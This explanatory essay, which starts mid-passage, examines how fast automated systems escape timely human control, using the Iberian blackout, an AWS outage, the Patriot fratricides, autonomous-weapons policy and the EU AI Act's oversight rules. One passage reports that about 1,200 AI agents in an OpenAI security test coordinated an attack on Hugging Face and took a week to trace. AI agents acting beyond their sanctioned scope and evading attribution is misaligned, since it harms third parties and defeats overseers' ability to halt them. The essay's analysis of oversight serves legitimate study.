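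The timing shows that load shedding did not start the cascade. At 12:33:18.4, the voltage at one power station was already 443.8 kV, more than any station connected to the 400 kV grid had to tolerate. Iberia lost synchronism with France at 12:33:19.6. Load shedding disconnected the first pumps about 0.6 seconds later and the first customers about 0.4 seconds after that.

The voltage continued to rise during the load shedding. Instruments at different places recorded 456 kV at 12:33:20.7, 465 kV at 12:33:22.3 and 485 kV at 12:33:23.1. These readings are consistent with the claim that load shedding raised the voltage, but power stations were disconnecting in the same seconds, which would also have raised it. Engineers would have to simulate the same collapse without load shedding to separate the two effects. Load shedding probably made the overvoltage worse, but by then the blackout was almost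 certainly unavoidable.

### Criteria that the grid still met

Grid operators plan for the *N−1 criterion*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain's grid met this criterion on the morning of the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, concluded that a series of circumstances had gone far beyond it. The criterion protects well against a single failure, but much less when each failure makes the next more likely.

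Red Eléctrica's daily calculations also assumed that other companies' power stations would all follow the rules, according to a separate news release (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The panel found that several had not.

Even the overvoltage did not formally count as a violation. Under European rules for classifying grid incidents, it would have counted only if the voltage had stayed above 110 per cent of its normal level for more than 30 seconds. In Spain it stayed above that level for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed, according to the part of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The oscillations did not count either. Investigators apply these rules afterwards, so the 30-second threshold did not cause the blackout, but it would not have warned anyone who used it as an alarm.

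Red Eléctrica and the power companies emphasise different causes. Red Eléctrica blamed power stations that disconnected wrongly or did not control voltage as required. EPRI, in a review sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, pointed out that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Those findings deserve more weight because experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grids led the investigation.

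### Amazon: two updaters in a race

In the Iberian blackout, power stations owned by many companies reacted to each other. Identical programs within one company can interact and fail in a similar way. On 19 October 2025, automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, erased the internet addresses of one of its databases. The resulting disruption lasted more than 14 hours and stopped the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

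AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure. Computers find the database, DynamoDB, by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS constantly adds and removes servers, so a program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, or *plan*. Another program, the Enactor, copies the latest plan into the directory. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

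With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and started to install it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced newer plans, and Enactor B quickly installed plan 110 everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 110 with plan 100. Its earlier check was now out of date.
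4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up and deleted plan 100 because it was so old. DynamoDB was now using that plan, so all its addresses disappeared.

After this, none of the Enactors could install a new plan, and engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which program acts first. Redundancy made it possible, because one Enactor could overtake another. Voting would not have helped, because each Enactor did what its rules required. Two simple safeguards might have prevented the outage. Enactor A could have repeated its check at the moment it changed the directory, and the clean-up program could have skipped any plan in use.

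### A recovery that caused more failures

AWS engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, about two and a half hours after the failure. But the automatic systems that depended on DynamoDB then had to catch up.

One AWS system manages the physical servers on which customers rent computing power. It must renew a temporary registration, called a *lease*, with each server, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before the system could complete them. The system put the failed attempts back in its queue and made no progress. For example, if the queue takes ten minutes to clear but each attempt expires after five, much of the work goes into attempts that have already failed. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming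 work and restarted parts of the system, and it had renewed all the leases by 5:28 am.

New servers then went into use before they had received all their network settings. Some failed automatic health checks even though they were working, and the system repeatedly removed them and put them back. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, causing it to take more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removal.

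AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove. That limit is particularly useful because it would work even if the next false alarm had a different cause.

### Checks on inputs and operating conditions

Many systems try to detect when they are outside their design envelope. A range check rejects impossible values, and a rate check rejects values that change impossibly fast. If an airliner's measured speed drops from 270 to 60 knots in one second, the reading is almost certainly wrong, because the aircraft would have to be slowing at about 11 g. A consistency check compares related measurements, such as airspeed and the speed given by satellite navigation, while allowing for wind.

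These checks can miss an answer that looks normal but is wrong. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term *silent failure* for a machine that keeps acting confidently on a wrong picture of the world. In its example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop safely. If something blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear space, it should not carry on, even if its map shows an open aisle. The same reasoning applies to an old map, because a forklift that can move at 2 metres per second could be a metre from where a map half a second old shows it.

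Developers can also declare the conditions in which a system may operate. For a driverless car, these conditions are called its *operational design domain*. If heavy snow is outside that domain, the car can stop or refuse a trip when it detects it. This works only for conditions that the developers listed and the car can measure. It also fails if nobody checks that the declared conditions hold, as when Red Eléctrica assumed that all power stations followed the rules.

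### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that has learned to recognise only vehicles may classify a horse as a motorcycle, sometimes with high confidence. Range checks cannot catch this, because every pixel has a normal value. Researchers have therefore developed ways to detect inputs unlike the training data, which they call *out-of-distribution detection*. The simplest methods treat low confidence from the network as a warning. Others measure how far the network's internal description of an input is from its descriptions of the training examples, or run several networks and check whether they disagree.

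Detectors work best on inputs that are very different from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an image recognition benchmark, compared many methods by how often they gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On a large set of everyday images, a simple method based on the model's confidence scored about 85 per cent for very different images, but only about 76 per cent for new categories that resembled the training ones. The best methods exceeded 95 per cent on the easier task but stayed below 80 per cent on the harder one. Newer detectors may do better, but a car is more likely to meet the harder kind of input, such as an unusual vehicle on an ordinary road.

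False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. No person could investigate them all, and a car that stopped for each one would make little progress.

Engineers could require three alarms in a row, with the third coming only 0.2 seconds after the first. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so one false alarm makes another more likely. If each false alarm had an even chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about 90 times an hour.

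Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of the failures in this section. For example, it may classify a wet road as familiar when the car has no measurement of how slippery the road is. Detecting an interaction between parts of a system also requires measurements of the whole system, such as the total generation lost in the last few seconds. ENTSO-E's panel recommends indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes, but a warning helps only if something can respond in time.

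### Perrow's argument that such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them. He developed the idea after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. In a system with *complex interactions*, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to pause or try something else. A system with both properties will eventually suffer a combination of failures that spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it follows from the system's structure, not because it is frequent.

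He also thought the usual remedies conflicted. Tightly coupled systems need central control and fixed responses because there is no time to improvise, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise. Extra safety devices may add interactions, as AWS's redundant Enactors did. Perrow concluded that abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons was the only acceptable solution.

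### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear plants ran dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. The researchers found that staff in these *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, reported small errors and watched for signs of trouble. In an emergency, decisions passed to the people with the most relevant knowledge, whatever their rank, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

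Critics doubted that these cases refuted Perrow. Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that they fitted Perrow's theory better. Organisations often concealed errors or failed to learn from them, and some near misses ended safely partly through luck. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that some of the successful organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. But Leveson and her colleagues considered Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can design systems with less coupling and complexity.

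Perrow's claim is hard to test because he did not say how often normal accidents should occur, so neither a long safe record nor a single accident can settle whether it is true. The Iberian blackout fits his description closely, since many small weaknesses combined within seconds. But ENTSO-E's panel found that the technology needed to fix them already existed, so this accident does not look inevitable.

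There had also been warnings. Six days before the blackout, overvoltage protection disconnected ten railway substations and an oil refinery, according to a Spanish university analysis by Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren. The panel had found similar root causes in a 2024 blackout in south-east Europe. An organisation that investigated every small failure might have acted on these events. But once the voltage started to climb, its staff would have had little more than a minute to connect the reactors, however well they worked together.

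## What people decide before and after the machine acts

Spain's grid operators had to connect their shunt reactors by hand because of a choice people made long before the blackout, when they had time to think. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work *systemic oversight*, in which people redesign or recalibrate a system to prevent future harm. The paper also describes *compliance oversight*, in which people enforce legal and contractual duties, and *real-time oversight*, in which a person corrects a single output before it does damage. Only real-time oversight becomes impossible when the machine is too fast.

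### Who may change, suspend or restart a system

If a competent person needs longer to review an action than the time budget allows, an organisation can either let the machine act within limits or leave the task unautomated. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives that choice to an *accountable owner*, a named person outside the team that builds or runs the system. The owner decides what the system is for, which actions it may take without approval and how much risk to accept. A supervisor watches the system, adjusts it within the owner's limits and can stop it. Operators approve individual actions when there is time.

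Owners should also give temporary changes an expiry date. With one, the price limit that Citigroup loosened in March 2020 would have tightened again long before the 2022 accident.

Suspending a protection is harder to regulate, because staff sometimes have to do it quickly. AWS engineers switched off the automatic removal of servers when they had evidence that it was misfiring. The London Metal Exchange's staff switched off its price bands knowing only that the bands were blocking trades, as they are designed to do. A sensible rule would require evidence that the protection is misfiring, a second person's agreement and a time limit.

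American nuclear rules treat restarting as a separate decision. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operating company must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. After an ordinary trip, the plant's own staff decide, and they can miss something important. On 22 February 1983, the automatic trip failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey, but an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. Staff restarted the reactor without noticing the failure. Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about half a minute later. Investigators found the first failure only after the second, when they checked the computer records. The Commission then told all plants to improve their reviews of unplanned trips.

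Organisations can check whether their reviewers and supervisors are effective. Ghanem suggests planting known errors to see how many of them reviewers catch, and holding drills to measure how long a halt takes. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes is probably not reviewing its work. To halt a system, someone must also know which one to stop. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security test coordinated with each other in July 2026. Their attack on the company Hugging Face was over in three days, but OpenAI took another week to identify its own agents as the likely source, according to its technical report.

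### Delegated limits for cyber defence

An intruder can copy files or spread malicious software through a network before anyone reads the first alert. Ghanem therefore proposes that the accountable owner authorise an *action envelope*, a set of limits on what the defending program may do without waiting for approval. The program takes actions within these limits immediately, and people check a sample of them later. Any other action needs approval first, and the program must not take it if there is no time to wait.

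To decide how much freedom to give, the owner considers how much damage a wrong action would do, how easily staff could undo it, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the program. Applied to particular actions, Ghanem's rules give results such as these:

| Action | Most freedom allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts | The program acts alone | It changes nothing on the network |
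| Block a suspicious address | The program acts within limits | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnect a working server | The program acts within limits | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Test an attack on a live system | A person approves it first | The approval names the target and sets a time limit |
| Retrain the attack detector | The accountable owner decides | An independent party tests the new version |

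The independent checker has to make different mistakes from the program it checks. Ghanem measures this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the program's errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30 per cent of the program's errors but only 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less useful than its general record suggests. Two AI models from different companies may still share many weaknesses if they were trained on the same public data.

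Programs can already do some security work without human help. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. This is good evidence that they can find and repair software flaws, but weaker evidence about what they should be free to do on a live network, where a mistake can disrupt a hospital or a bank.

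### What reversible means in practice

Ghanem's main requirement for an action inside the envelope is that staff can reverse it within a time the organisation can tolerate. That includes the time they need to discover the mistake:

*t*(notice) + *t*(restore) ≤ *t*(tolerable)

Suppose a hospital can manage without its laboratory computer for 20 minutes. If the security program disconnects the computer by mistake, and staff need 10 minutes to notice and 5 to reconnect it, the hospital stays within its limit. At night, the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to respond, so the same mistake would exceed the limit. The hospital could make the disconnection expire after 15 minutes, but this might let a real intruder back in. It could also keep a second computer ready, which would extend the time it can manage without the first.

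The test of whether an action can be undone has to cover its consequences as well as the command. A program can reconnect a server in seconds, but if doctors were relying on that server during an operation, reconnecting it won't undo an injury. The envelope of permitted actions also needs a limit on their total number, because blocking one account for ten minutes is harmless in most companies, but blocking every account may stop all work.

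### When the action cannot be undone

Suppose an intruder is copying patient records and will finish in 30 seconds. The program could destroy the server's only encryption key, which would make the records unreadable to everyone. The hospital has no backup, so nobody could reverse this. Under Ghanem's definition of the envelope, the program is not allowed to destroy the key, and no person can approve it in time.

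But the theft would be irreversible too. Let *W* be the cost of losing the records, *S* the cost of the theft and *p* the probability that the theft is real. Destroying the key costs *W* whether or not there is a thief, and doing nothing costs *p* × *S* on average. On cost alone, the program should act if

*p* > *W* / *S*

If losing the records would cost £1 million and the theft £5 million, the threshold is a 20 per cent probability of theft. At 90 per cent, doing nothing costs £4.5 million on average, so the ban on irreversible actions raises the expected loss by £3.5 million.

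There is still a good reason for the ban. The program estimates *p* from data that an attacker may control, so someone who wanted the records destroyed could fake a theft to trigger the program. Disconnecting the server would also stop a real theft, and staff could reconnect it afterwards. In cyber defence, the requirement leads designers to look for reversible substitutes like this, which they can often find.

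Missile defence has no equivalent. Nobody can recall an interceptor that has hit an aircraft, but a missile that gets through may kill just as many people, so reversibility cannot decide such cases. Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than his definition, because they allow an urgent action if it is either easy to reverse or open to an independent check. The safety of an irreversible action then depends on the quality of that check. Ghanem presents his framework's central claims as hypotheses, and the most important one, that AI models building, defending and testing the same software fail together, has not yet been tested directly.

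### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles killed three friendly airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

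The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, and Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, nearly half the number of real ones.

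Commanders had ten days between the two fatal accidents, far longer than any operator had. They ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew in the second case was ordered to ready its launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. People had meant only to prepare for a decision, but with the system in that mode, they had already allowed it to fire.

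### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it manually. The appropriate level can vary between weapons and situations.

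Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, but the department can waive these reviews for urgent military need (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The same source quotes a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through a review. The reviews may have had little practical effect in their first seven years, or developers may have avoided weapons that would need them.

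The policy is now changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future, but it envisages a smaller human role than the reply does. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due in early September, but news coverage of a congressional hearing on 16 September still cited the 2023 version.

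CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the new version should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. This change is sensible because if software chooses a target and a separate drone strikes it, reviewing only the drone would miss the most important decision, the choice of target.

Congress may write some requirements into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The Defense Department would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.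 A House draft, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, calls for guidelines on AI that recommends or influences the use of force, even if a person makes the final decision.

Neither draft is law. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

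### Slow the machine so that a person can decide

Supporters of live approval argue that much of the time pressure comes from design choices. Designers can build systems that detect threats earlier, or that wait when a delay would do little harm. A person may also have information the system lacks, for example that friendly aircraft are due back at that time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay when necessary. It would not apply to systems that stop incoming weapons, such as those that protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds.

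The group bases its figure mainly on research into drivers who take over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. This is reasonable evidence that a delay of less than three seconds would be useless, but not that five seconds is enough. A targeting officer may have a harder task than a driver looking at a road, such as judging whether a radio signal really comes from the vehicle in a satellite image. The group takes its upper limit from research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to tell friends from enemies. But working from an old position is a different problem from taking time to think about a current one.

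A five-second minimum delay also does not guarantee five seconds of attention to each decision. If one officer supervises ten systems and all of them recommend attacks at once, the officer has half a second for each recommendation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem at the September hearing. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes her as telling members of Congress, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." A better rule would limit how many decisions can await one person's approval at a time and specify what information that person must see.

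The proposed exemption for incoming weapons has a serious weakness. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so a system that applied the exemption by its own classification would have skipped the delay in the case the group uses to argue for that delay. The exemption should instead depend on where the defensive weapon is and what it can hit, which people can decide beforehand. For example, a launcher that can reach only objects within 100 metres of a vehicle cannot shoot down an aircraft at 15,000 feet.

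### Make the judgement in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-second approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one approaching. They can use its movements, the time of day and the behaviour of people nearby to judge whether it is dangerous. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can include them in a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model built on extensive data, he argues, a tired soldier with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

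Whether the soldier or the model decides, the decision involves a tradeoff between missing threats and harming civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should set that balance in advance, so that it doesn't vary with each soldier's stress or fatigue. People would still monitor the system during operations, but for signs of a general failure, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and not to overrule single decisions.

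This is convincing when the person has no more information than the machine. It is weaker when a soldier can see or hear something the designers left out, such as a child's voice. The designers' judgement may also be wrong. The Patriot's balance between false alarms and missed missiles suited a heavier missile attack than Iraq launched, and aircraft crews died as a result. But no operator could have corrected that balance in ten seconds, whereas commanders and engineers could change it between engagements.

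### Forbid what nobody can control

A third position is to forbid a use when people cannot review each action and engineers cannot show in advance that the system will behave acceptably. A nominal supervisor would then only hide the lack of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

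The AI company Anthropic took a narrower position in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence but called today's leading AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That position could change if the evidence improves. The Senate committee's draft would unconditionally ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is the clearest case for prohibition, because an error would be catastrophic and irreversible, and no realistic test is possible.

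The main objection is that an enemy may ignore the ban, and a country whose weapons wait for human approval could lose to one whose weapons do not. A complete ban could also remove defences that protect people, such as systems that shoot down mortar shells in flight. These are good reasons to exempt a narrow, thoroughly tested defensive system, but weaker reasons to use a system that its own side cannot predict, because its first victims may be friendly forces, as they were in 2003.

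The three positions fit different actions. If a delay would do little harm, people should have enough time to decide. If a delay is physically impossible, designers should have to show that the machine's limits work in realistic conditions, including ones where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. If they cannot show this, nobody should use the system. Military advantage is the hardest case, because a commander can nearly always claim that waiting is dangerous. A waiver should therefore require a named official's approval and a later review.

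### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Developers can build them into the system or specify steps for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

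- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

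Article 14 will not directly cover most of the fast systems in aviation, finance and war. The Act excludes military uses and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. Its list of high-risk uses omits ordinary share trading but includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, such as a program that protects a grid from excessive voltage.

Suppose such a program develops a fault and wrongly disconnects a power line every two seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice and press the stop button will lose ten lines. The button is useful if the grid can survive that loss, but if the third disconnection causes a blackout, the button comes too late and the program needs an automatic limit of two disconnections. Pressing the button may also be dangerous, because the grid still needs protection after the program stops. Stopping safely therefore requires a fallback,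 such as simpler voltage controls that take over immediately.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to describe how little a stop button lets a person do. It treats the person as an *oracle*, an outside source that a program can consult. A *real query* is a question whose answer can change the program's possible results other than by stopping it. In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries, and the person can only halt the program or let it finish. In *endpoint action*, the program makes one real query at the end and returns the person's answer. In *involved interaction*, the person answers several real queries, and the answers affect the program's later steps.

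For example, a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject allows only trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver can make the final choice. If it also asks where to stop and what to avoid as it plans, the driver helps design the route. Chiodo and colleagues warn that laws such as Article 14 overlook these differences in human involvement.

A stop button alone cannot provide effective oversight of the first harmful action when actions take milliseconds, though it may prevent later ones. Article 14 also accepts measures built into the system, so a developer could argue that tested limits, a safe fallback and a button to prevent repetition are together proportionate to the risk. That seems the most sensible reading for a fast protective system, but the article's duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to rule on it.

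### Who answers when the system fails

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can keep a faulty system in use, because an organisation that blames the operator has less reason to repair the machine. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

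It is difficult to assign blame for the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. She was partly to blame because she was not watching the road, but Uber had also made a mistake by choosing to rely on one person's constant attention. A court that considers only the last few seconds before a crash will miss the company's mistake.

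The case for holding designers and deployers liable is strongest when the machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene. They choose the time budget, the limits and the fallback, and can pay to improve them. Having to pay for accidents gives them a reason to do so. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the person in the driving seat will not face prosecution for the way an approved car drives itself. A company will be responsible for the car's behaviour instead. The driver will become responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so.

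EU countries must also apply a revised product liability directive from December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage from a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a faulty trading program.

Liability should not fall on designers alone, because a company that buys a safe system can loosen its limits, skip maintenance or use it in conditions the designer excluded. Santoro suggests extending military law's distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy and authorise it. An engineer who followed sound procedures would then face different consequences from one who ignored a known fault. This is fairer than blaming whoever was nearest, but people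 who share responsibility can each blame someone else. Naming an accountable owner before the system goes into use makes that harder.

Chiodo and colleagues point out that when a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, outsiders can follow the reasoning more easily but find it harder to say who caused the result. After a fast automatic action, investigators can more easily trace responsibility to those who designed and authorised the system, because few people were involved at the time, but they may struggle to learn why the machine acted.

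They therefore need detailed records and an organisation that can study them. The Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and learn from it. Military Times reports that in May 2026 the department's inspector general found that the programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to an attack on civilians. Without that ability, commanders cannot correct a faulty limit before the next attack, and a court may have only the operator's approval to examine.
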